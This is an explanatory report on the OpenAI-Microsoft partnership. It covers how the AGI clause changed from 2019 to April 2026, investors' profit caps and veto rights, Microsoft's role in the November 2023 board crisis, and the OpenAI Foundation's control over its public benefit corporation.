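The test was based on a sum of money but still left room for judgment. According to the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed the "ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI could present a forecast instead of earning them first, and Microsoft could dispute it with a lower one. The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, which would have made an early claim to have reached AGI hard to defend.

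WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement before it could claim to have reached sufficient AGI. Yet *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) says that, until the October deal, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Both accounts can be right if the contract set two thresholds, so that the board could declare AGI as the charter defined it and needed Microsoft's consent only for the profit test. That would also explain why, as Nolan reports, Microsoft still worried about a premature declaration.

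The Decoder reported that, according to a source who spoke to The Information, Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the clause could not have kept any technology from Microsoft before then. But if Microsoft had already held post-AGI rights, it would have had little reason to fear an early declaration or to bargain for those rights in 2025.

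### October 2025: a panel of experts

The terms that accompanied OpenAI's recapitalization moved the final decision on AGI from OpenAI to an independent expert panel. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but the panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would no longer need to go to court to resist a doubtful declaration, because it would have little effect until the panel agreed.

Microsoft also had less to lose from a declaration of AGI. The 2019 clause had excluded AGI from its licence, but according to OpenAI's summary, the new terms gave Microsoft rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails were or who would set them.

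A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through Azure. OpenAI would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of new revenue, although payments already due would have been spread over a longer period. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030.

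The agreement defined research IP (intellectual property) as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. The category included models intended only for research or for use inside OpenAI. For other models, it excluded the architecture (the model's design), the weights (its parameters), and the code for running and fine-tuning them. Microsoft kept its rights to the excluded items through 2032.

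| What OpenAI has made | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| A model for sale, including its weights and architecture | Through 2032, even if the model is AGI |
| Confidential training methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| A model for research or internal use only | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Consumer hardware | None |

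The treatment of internal models preserved part of the original exception. A laboratory can keep its most powerful system for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. After a verified declaration, OpenAI could have withheld that internal system from Microsoft without breaking the agreement. Nolan reports that Microsoft had no access to the weights or core architecture of research models even before AGI. OpenAI's summary suggests otherwise, since it counts internal models as research IP and gives Microsoft rights to research IP until AGI or 2030.

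### Was the panel ever appointed?

There is no public sign that it was. A week after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* reported that the companies had not published criteria for the panel or said who would sit on it. In February 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft published a joint statement from the two companies to reassure investors and customers. The statement confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but did not repeat the definition or name any panel members.

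The companies may have planned to choose the panel only after a declaration. That would have saved them from paying experts to wait, but they would then have had to agree on the panel's members when billions of dollars depended on its decision. Parties to commercial contracts often deal with this by having each side pick one expert and those two pick a third. OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose whether they had such a procedure.

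The panel also could not start a review itself. As OpenAI described it, the panel verified a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it could correct a false claim of AGI but could not act if OpenAI falsely denied having reached it.

### April 2026: a licence with a date

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI terms with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would continue through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.

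Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents the end of these payments as what Microsoft received for giving up its exclusivity. The immediate cause of the talks was also commercial. The Decoder cites a report that OpenAI planned to sell its products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft feared this would breach the Azure contract. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

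Observers generally concluded that the clause was gone. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and Willison both read the words about technological progress that way. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reports that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal obligation to announce AGI. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the panel, so Exame's conclusion is plausible, but the published terms alone do not establish it.

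The announcement also leaves out research IP, since it covers only "models and products" and the October agreement had treated research methods separately. Microsoft may have kept its rights to the methods through 2030 or given them up. If it kept them, the companies must also have decided whether AGI would still end those rights early, and without a panel it is unclear who would determine that AGI had been reached.

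### One declaration under each version

Suppose that on 1 June 2027 OpenAI's board declares that a new system, Juniper, is AGI. Microsoft sells office software that runs on an earlier model, Alder, and wants to switch to Juniper. OpenAI also has a stronger version of Juniper that only its own researchers use. Assume that OpenAI's revenue will be $100 billion in each year from 2028 to 2030, and that it owes Microsoft 20% of it.

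Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft can keep using Alder but has no right to either version of Juniper. Its customers stay on the older model while competitors' products improve. Microsoft can sue for bad faith, but OpenAI holds the technology while Microsoft tries to persuade a court to act.

The 2023 terms reverse these positions if OpenAI relies on sufficient AGI. OpenAI must then argue that Juniper can generate about $100 billion for early investors, two years before it expects its first annual profit. Microsoft refuses to agree and keeps using Juniper, so OpenAI is the one that has to go to court. If the board could still declare AGI by itself under the charter's definition, it would do so instead, and Microsoft would be back in its 2019 position.

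Under the October 2025 terms, the declaration goes to the panel. If the panel verifies it on 31 December 2027, Microsoft may put Juniper into its software and use it through 2032, subject to the safety guardrails. Microsoft loses its exclusivity, and it loses OpenAI's research methods and the internal version of Juniper three years early. It also loses its share of revenue from 2028 to 2030, which would have been 3 × 20% × $100 billion, or $60 billion. If the panel rejects the declaration, Microsoft keeps all of this. The February 2026 statement did not change these terms.

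Under the April 2026 terms, the declaration has no known effect on Microsoft's licence or its payments. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to Juniper through 2032 and collects up to $60 billion, depending on a cap that the announcement does not disclose. Microsoft's right to the internal version is unclear.

| Terms | Who decides | Test | What Microsoft loses in 2027 | How it can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
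| 2019 | OpenAI's board | The charter's definition | Both versions of Juniper | Sue for bad faith |
| 2023, sufficient AGI | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | The charter's idea plus about $100 billion for early investors | Nothing until it agrees or loses in court | Refuse to agree |
| October 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI, then the expert panel | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | Exclusivity, research methods, the internal version and the revenue share | Contest the claim before the panel |
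| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing known | No need to object |

Only the 2019 terms, and the board's separate power if it still existed in 2023, would keep Juniper itself from Microsoft. By October 2025, the dispute would mostly be about money and research secrets.

### Why the clause did not last

When a contract moves billions of dollars on a single event, both sides must be able to recognize that event. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* lists difficulties with the charter's definition of AGI. It is unclear which people a system must outperform, and the economic value of many jobs is hard to measure. Testing a system properly may also be impossible until companies deploy it, which they may delay for legal or ethical reasons.

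Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, in which investors lose their money if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. Early bonds had opaque terms, and a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. The buyer of a biotechnology company may similarly promise a further payment if US regulators approve a drug by a certain date.

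No objective measurement can show when a system has become AGI. The 2023 profit test came closest, but it measured OpenAI's earning power, not the risk of sharing its technology. The charter's definition is also a poor guide to that risk. A system that does most office work better than people might be safe to license, while a much narrower system that is good at designing weapons might be dangerous. A test of dangerous capabilities would have suited the clause's purpose better, though evaluators would still have had to agree on where to set the limit.

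OpenAI's own account of AGI made a single trigger harder to defend. In July 2024 it described progress on a scale of five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organization. A Fortune newsletter (2024) said it was unclear which level counted as AGI, and that Google DeepMind's researchers had published a very different scale. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it now viewed the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder pointed out that this contradicted the October contract, which depended on a single declaration.

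The executives were no more consistent. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Late that year, according to Reuters, he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. His statement had no known contractual consequence. Nadella's preferred test was world economic growth of 10% a year, and he called any company's claim to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

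Each of them had a financial reason for his view. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Reuters expected those payments to largely end if AGI arrived. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration, and Microsoft from a late one or none. The directors who would make the declaration were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission first, but they also controlled the company that would save the money, so even a sincere finding would have looked self-serving. The panel addressed this problem, though OpenAI kept full control over when to claim it had reached AGI.

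The clause was also useful to OpenAI without a declaration of AGI. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* noted that the board's power to make one gave OpenAI leverage in renegotiations. OpenAI needed that leverage in 2025 because it could not restructure without Microsoft's consent. The talks grew so bitter that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint against Microsoft, according to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. A threat to declare AGI could put pressure on Microsoft even if OpenAI's engineers thought AGI was years away.

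This bargaining may have affected what OpenAI published. WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not released a paper drafted by its researchers, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which graded AI systems by level of capability instead of giving one definition of AGI. Some people familiar with the matter told the magazine that people inside OpenAI had cited the Microsoft partnership as a reason to hold the paper back. OpenAI denied holding it back to protect the partnership, and another source said the paper had not met the company's technical standards.

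The evidence does not settle who was right, but the motive is easy to understand. If OpenAI had published a scale and placed its current models low on it, Microsoft could have quoted the paper in court to challenge any AGI declaration made soon afterwards. A laboratory with such a clause has a reason to stay vague about its systems' capabilities, even though regulators and the public need it to be precise. The companies could have reduced this conflict by having an outside body measure those capabilities from the start.

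### The case for a predictable licence

OpenAI presented the April terms as an improvement for both companies, writing that their "greater predictability" would strengthen the companies' joint ability to build and run AI platforms. The argument has some force, because Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into products that its customers use for years, and it could promise them little while a vote by OpenAI's board might cut off the next model. Exame makes a similar point, that Microsoft's investment no longer depends on an abstract definition that is hard to prove.

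OpenAI also benefited. Reuters noted that the company was preparing to go public, and that a sudden change in what it owed Microsoft would have greatly affected its finances. Investors can now estimate the payments through 2030 without guessing when AGI will arrive. OpenAI can also sell through any cloud provider, although Microsoft's Azure remains the primary one.

Analysts saw other benefits in the looser relationship. Wes Miller of the research firm Directions on Microsoft told Foley that the deal might distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. David Berry, the other analyst Foley cited, thought both companies gained from a general shift towards using models from several suppliers. Microsoft was already working with Anthropic, so it had less need for an exclusive claim on OpenAI.

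There is also a safety argument for the change. The old clause rewarded OpenAI for exaggerating its progress towards AGI and Microsoft for denying it. OpenAI no longer saves money by declaring AGI, so a future announcement would be more credible. Its researchers can also publish a scale of capabilities without giving Microsoft evidence for a lawsuit over the licence.

OpenAI gave up its contractual means of keeping a very powerful product from its largest outside investor. The October terms had already removed most of that protection in exchange for guardrails that neither company described, and the April announcement does not mention guardrails. If OpenAI now develops a model that it considers too dangerous to share, it cannot place the model outside the licence by declaring it to be AGI. It would have to decline to release the model or rely on contract terms that the public has not seen.

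The companies could have made the agreement more predictable and still kept part of the exception. They could have fixed the payments by date, as they did, and let an independent evaluator suspend Microsoft's access to a model that failed specified safety tests. Microsoft would have accepted uncertainty only about dangerous models, and OpenAI would have gained no revenue from the test result.

Altman told CNBC, according to Reuters, that AGI is a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI is therefore not making new deals that end when it arrives. AGI may still matter in OpenAI's contract with Amazon, which contributed to a $110 billion funding round in early 2026. Reuters cites a report that a large part of Amazon's money could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Under such terms, declaring AGI would bring OpenAI more money from Amazon without taking any technology away from Amazon.

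## Profit caps, investor vetoes and the power to hire the staff

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest funder and its licensee. OpenAI's founders had tried to limit what investors could gain by capping their returns and leaving the nonprofit in charge. Microsoft's funding still gave it a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, but its ability to hire OpenAI's staff proved more powerful in November 2023.

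### How the profit cap worked

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) explained that each investor would negotiate a cap in advance, and that the nonprofit would own any returns above the caps. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later. Investors also had to accept that the company's duty to its charter came before their returns.

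The investors' returns were capped but not guaranteed. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, through which OpenAI's employees held stakes, warns on its first page that the company may never make a profit. It also leaves OpenAI free to spend all its cash on research.

The first cap was very high, at 100 times the investment. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that he had invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. He could therefore receive up to $5 billion, five times what the whole company was worth when he invested. The Next Web reports that the University of Michigan invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion.

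Microsoft was not part of that first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, according to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported from deal documents that Microsoft could make up to $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to its board that month also projected a $92 billion return. Elon Musk's lawyer questioned Satya Nadella about the memo in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, and Nadella confirmed the figures, according to GeekWire.

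Microsoft's cap was therefore about seven times its investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the 100-fold limit to Microsoft and calculates a cap of $1.3 trillion, which the memo contradicts. OpenAI has not published a multiple for each round. The $92 billion cap covers all three of Microsoft's investments, which Quartz (2026) lists as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", which fits Microsoft's average multiple.

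The nonprofit also had a capped claim. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk that the 2023 agreement valued the nonprofit's contribution of intellectual property at $60.8 million and gave it a target of $6.08 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). All the participants' targets totaled $275 billion, so the nonprofit's share was a little over 2%.

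| Contributor | Contribution | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinod Khosla | $50 million | $5 billion, at the first-round cap | 100 |
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion, plus whatever remained above all the caps | 100, before the remainder |
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion, before yearly increases | 7.1 |

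The nonprofit also had to wait for its share of the profits. Under the terms that Fortune saw, the earliest investors would first recover their investment. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. After that, Microsoft would take 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%, according to *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023).

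Leaving aside the earliest investors' small contributions, Microsoft would recover its money once OpenAI had earned $17.3 billion in profit. Microsoft would then be $79 billion short of its cap. With a 49% share of profit, it would reach the cap after OpenAI earned another $161 billion, of which the nonprofit would receive about $3.2 billion.

### Why the cap might never have bound

A footnote in Smith's memo described a 20% annual increase in Microsoft's target from 2025. After four increases, the target would be:

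$92 billion × 1.2^4 ≈ $191 billion

The increases would continue until OpenAI had paid the target, so they worked like interest on a debt. The first increase would add $18.4 billion to Microsoft's claim, which would keep growing unless OpenAI paid Microsoft more than that in a year. If the same rate applied to the whole $275 billion, OpenAI would have to pay out more than $55 billion a year to reduce the total, compared with revenue of a little over $20 billion in 2025.

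OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. By then, five increases would have raised the combined targets to about $684 billion, and OpenAI would have needed to pay out $137 billion a year to stop them from growing. If it paid investors only from ordinary profits, it might never have reached the targets, in which case the nonprofit would never have received the excess that the cap was supposed to provide.

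A stock market listing or a sale could still have made the cap matter. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. Two increases would have raised the $275 billion to $396 billion, leaving $456 billion on paper for the nonprofit. The nonprofit would actually have received less, because investors who joined after 2023 would also have had claims, and the buyers who set that price were paying for shares without a cap. Its portion would also have shrunk if OpenAI had grown more slowly than the targets. If OpenAI had grown 10% a year, the investors' claims would have equaled the company's entire value in about nine years.

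As early as July 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, noted in an email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from its capped return. GeekWire found the email among the court exhibits.

The cap did not apply to those sales. In 2025 OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, more than twice Microsoft's original maximum return, although Microsoft must pay for the data centres from that money. A profit cap therefore leaves much of an investor's benefit uncapped when the investor is also the developer's main supplier.

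### The veto over major decisions

OpenAI's capped-profit company began as a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money. The nonprofit was the general partner and Microsoft was a limited partner. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire describes, listed "Major Decisions" that the company could not take without the limited partners' consent. Unless they agreed, it could not merge, dissolve itself, pay money out to its partners or reorganize.

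Major decisions required approval by a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed $1 billion, or 85% of the total, and the others about $176 million combined. Microsoft's vote alone therefore determined whether the limited partners approved a decision.

The right allowed Microsoft to refuse a merger but not to order one. Microsoft also had no director on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat and had not used it. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, later testified that the company had "zero voting rights". After the events of November 2023, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Meyer (2024) welcomed the decision in *It's for the best that Microsoft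 and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*.

Investors often ask for vetoes like this one, since without them a company could take their money and then rewrite the terms. But Microsoft's veto conflicted with one of OpenAI's safety commitments. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if investors received nothing. Three months later, OpenAI's memo listed mergers among the decisions that needed the limited partners' approval. OpenAI could have argued that its charter came first, since every investor had signed a statement saying so. Microsoft could have replied that the charter governed how OpenAI used its powers and did not give it the power to merge without consent.

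### How OpenAI negotiated the end of the cap

Microsoft's veto became valuable when OpenAI wanted to abandon the capped-profit form. In December 2024 OpenAI's board announced plans for a public benefit corporation, which the company called "Project Watershed" internally. Fortune (2024) reported that the existing structure made it harder to raise money. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the conversion.

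OpenAI also faced a deadline, because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on it completing the recapitalization by the end of 2025. Microsoft could delay without losing a funding round of its own. Semafor had noted in 2024 that Microsoft was in a strong bargaining position in OpenAI's fundraising because it was first in line for the profits.

Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on OpenAI's value to convert Microsoft's capped claim into ordinary shares. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. Each bank's figure favoured its client, since a fixed claim is a larger share of a less valuable company. A $50 billion claim, for example, would be 28% of a company worth $177 billion but 14% of one worth $353 billion.

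In September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum that gave Microsoft a 32.5% stake in OpenAI. The SoftBank round diluted this to about 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion when the deal closed in October. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud contracts and received the $250 billion Azure commitment. Microsoft's returns were no longer capped, and its stake was already worth more than the old $92 billion maximum.

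The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received a stake of about 26%. It also kept control of the new corporation, according to a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Whether the exchange was fair depends on what OpenAI is eventually worth. If the old caps would have totalled $396 billion in 2026, the 26% stake and the excess over the caps are each worth $139 billion when OpenAI is worth about $535 billion. The exchange leaves the nonprofit better off only if OpenAI is worth less than that.

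Critics expect OpenAI to be worth far more than that. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* compares a possible listing at $1 trillion with columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. On those numbers, the nonprofit would have had a claim to more than $700 billion, compared with about $260 billion from its stake. The comparison leaves out the yearly increases in the caps, which would have reduced the nonprofit's claim, and assumes that investors would have financed a trillion-dollar company under the old caps. Even so, an outside investor had to approve the terms on which the charity gave up its claim, and those terms also removed the limit on that investor's own returns.

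### November 2023 as a test of control

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had by then provided $13 billion, had no say in the decision. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of the decision.

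The board had used the power that the structure gave it, but it could not make the staff stay. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours. That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave.

Microsoft offered them another place to work. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

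Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. The Aestas agreement helps explain why the estimate was so high. Employees earned their stakes over four years and lost the unearned part if they left. They could also lose the earned part if they did not sign a release of legal claims within 60 days. Microsoft offered to match both pay and unearned stakes, which removed OpenAI's main financial hold on its staff. OpenAI also could not rely on banning employees from joining a competitor, because California law voids most such bans.

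Microsoft also had much of what the team would have needed to carry on, including its licence and data centres. But the new subsidiary would have been hard to reconcile with the reported research ban. If the ban covered Microsoft's affiliates, OpenAI's board could have sued, but it would have been defending a laboratory that had lost most of its researchers.

By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return and asking Microsoft's executives about possible directors. According to GeekWire's description of an unredacted copy of their messages, Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

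Altman returned that night with a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one left of the four directors who had dismissed him. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were no longer on the board.

Musk's lawyers later argued that Microsoft had in effect chosen the charity's directors. Nadella replied that Altman had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones. The messages suggest that Microsoft influenced the choice of directors but did not control it. Smith called Summers "too risky", for example, and Summers joined anyway. But Nadella's objections to Greene and Gordon concerned Microsoft's competition with Google and Amazon, not the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

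The job offer probably mattered more than the comments on candidates. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission, because it made the employees' threats to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Staff had already been talking of resigning before Nadella made his public offer, and he said he had wanted to keep them from going to Microsoft's competitors. Whatever his motive, the directors now faced the prospect of controlling a company with few employees while its former team worked for an investor that was not bound by the charter.

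### Hiring a laboratory without buying it

Four months later Microsoft did hire most of the staff of a laboratory, Inflection, a start-up and public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi. Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. Press reports put Microsoft's payment at about $650 million, most of it for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection continued under new management and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

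The two plans had similar parts: a licence to the technology, jobs for the people who made it, and no purchase of the company. The main difference was that Inflection agreed to the arrangement and its investors got money back, whereas Microsoft prepared to absorb OpenAI's team without the board's agreement. Inflection's price was also far lower, at roughly $9 million per employee. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so $25 billion came to more than $30 million each.

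Inflection's public benefit purpose stayed with the company and did not bind Suleyman's team at Microsoft. Competition authorities can still review these deals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection hiring counted as a merger, but cleared it because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

A developer could try to prevent such a move by having its investor promise not to hire its staff. American competition authorities treat a bare no-hire agreement between employers as illegal, but a narrow one that supports a genuine investment partnership may qualify as an ancillary restraint. The agreement would bind only the investor that signed it. OpenAI's researchers could have gone to Google or Anthropic instead, though few other employers could have hired the whole team within days.

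### Whether the mission can survive its financing

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* presents the events of November 2023 as part of a wider pattern. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments, partly because directors fear a takeover by someone who promises higher profits. The chapter adapts the idea to private AI companies. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but gave large stakes to employees and suppliers they could not do without, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders want profit, as shareholders do, and can also stop the work if employees leave or suppliers cut off access to their computers.

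The value of OpenAI's shares gives the argument some support. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, some investors had considered writing their stakes down to zero, so employees who expected to sell had good reason to want Altman back.

Court documents show that Microsoft's money had influenced OpenAI well before then. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told staff they needed to reach to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI needed that investment, so Microsoft did not need a veto or a board seat to have this influence.

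There is still little evidence for the theory. The chapter calls its own account of the crisis speculative. Employees may have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because the board barely explained its decision. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. A board that had explained its case and prepared a successor might have kept more of the staff. If so, the outcome reflects poor execution as well as the power of money.

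OpenAI replies that its mission was impossible without large investors. In 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian (2019) compared this with the charity United Way, which raises $4.6 billion a year. OpenAI's early history supports Altman's claim. In 2017 it asked Microsoft for so much computing that a Microsoft executive called the request a "non-starter" because of the cost. Khosla says that Musk held back a pledged $1 billion while demanding control. Microsoft invested large sums only after OpenAI could offer it a return.

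In January 2023, OpenAI credited its capped-profit structure with letting it raise the capital it needed. Less than two years later, it cited the need for capital as a reason to replace that structure. The two positions are compatible because its costs had grown enormously. But the need for capital does not explain every concession. OpenAI could have taken Microsoft's $1 billion while limiting any single partner's share of the vote, or exempting a safety merger from the veto. Microsoft might have refused such terms, though the court documents that GeekWire describes do not show OpenAI asking for them.

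Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard criticize the structure from the opposite side. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, they object to letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit investors must give up. They found only one earlier example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever, where they say the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If they are right, a stronger nonprofit board in 2023 might have made matters worse. But one case is weak evidence for that, and a serious AI accident would harm many people besides investors and guardians.

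OpenAI has since reduced one source of Microsoft's power by spreading its computing across several suppliers, including a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025. OpenAI's dependence on staff is harder to reduce. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests tying employees' shares to safety results, so that they would receive fewer after accidents. It concedes that safety is difficult to measure and that whoever measured it would have great influence over pay. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, so a researcher could collect the shares long before the danger in her work became apparent.

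## Nonprofit control and the safety committee at OpenAI

The recapitalization left the OpenAI Foundation, the old nonprofit under a new name, in control of OpenAI Group PBC, which employs the researchers and trains and sells the models. Many of the rules governing their relationship exist because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on them before agreeing not to oppose the recapitalization. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General on 27 October 2025. Delaware's conditions followed a day later and are nearly the same; the Delaware Department of Justice lists them in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

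### Who appoints the directors

The Foundation's stake in the PBC is slightly smaller than Microsoft's, but the Foundation controls the company through Class N common stock, a separate class of shares that only it holds. As long as it keeps these shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation could therefore sell ordinary shares to pay for its charitable work and still choose the PBC's board. Only the Foundation's directors can decide to give up the Class N shares.

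The other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, reports that the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the company, gives them this power. Removal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

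If each share carries one vote, shareholders would find it hard to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. At closing, employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and 74% together with Microsoft. A removal therefore needed the support of Microsoft and most of the other shareholders. On a board of eight, they could dismiss two directors a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The threat of removal might still make a director hesitate before holding up a profitable product.

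The memorandum also lists changes that the PBC cannot make without the Foundation's written approval. Before approving some of them, the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice. This gives the state time to examine the change and, if necessary, go to court, but the memorandum does not give the state a veto.

| Change | Foundation's approval | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC's mission | Required | 21 days |
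| A merger or sale that transfers control of the PBC | Required | 21 days |
| A sale of material assets that leaves control where it is | Required | None |
| The PBC's corporate governance guidelines | Required | None |
| New shares that can vote on directors | Required, except for some Class B shares | 21 days if a charter amendment materially weakens the Class N rights |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not on the approval list | 21 days |
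| The powers of the Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's own decision | Advance notice of material changes, with no fixed period |
| The text of the OpenAI Charter | Not on the approval list | None |

### The mission and the Charter

The PBC and the Foundation share the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) found that the nonprofit changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings, and that the 2025 filing no longer mentioned safety. But the memorandum relies on the version in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI cannot change the mission by rewording a tax form.

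On safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. A PBC's board would usually balance these interests. If delaying a model for more testing would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales, a director may not count the lost sales as a reason against the delay.

Directors can follow the rule without being cautious, because the mission includes benefit as well as safety. An executive can argue in good faith that a new model will help doctors, or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful competitor, and a director who accepts either argument has still considered only the mission.

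The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not expressly covering decisions such as lobbying. If the PBC spent money to defeat a law on AI testing, its directors could treat that as ordinary business and take profits into account, even though the law might affect safety more than any single release.

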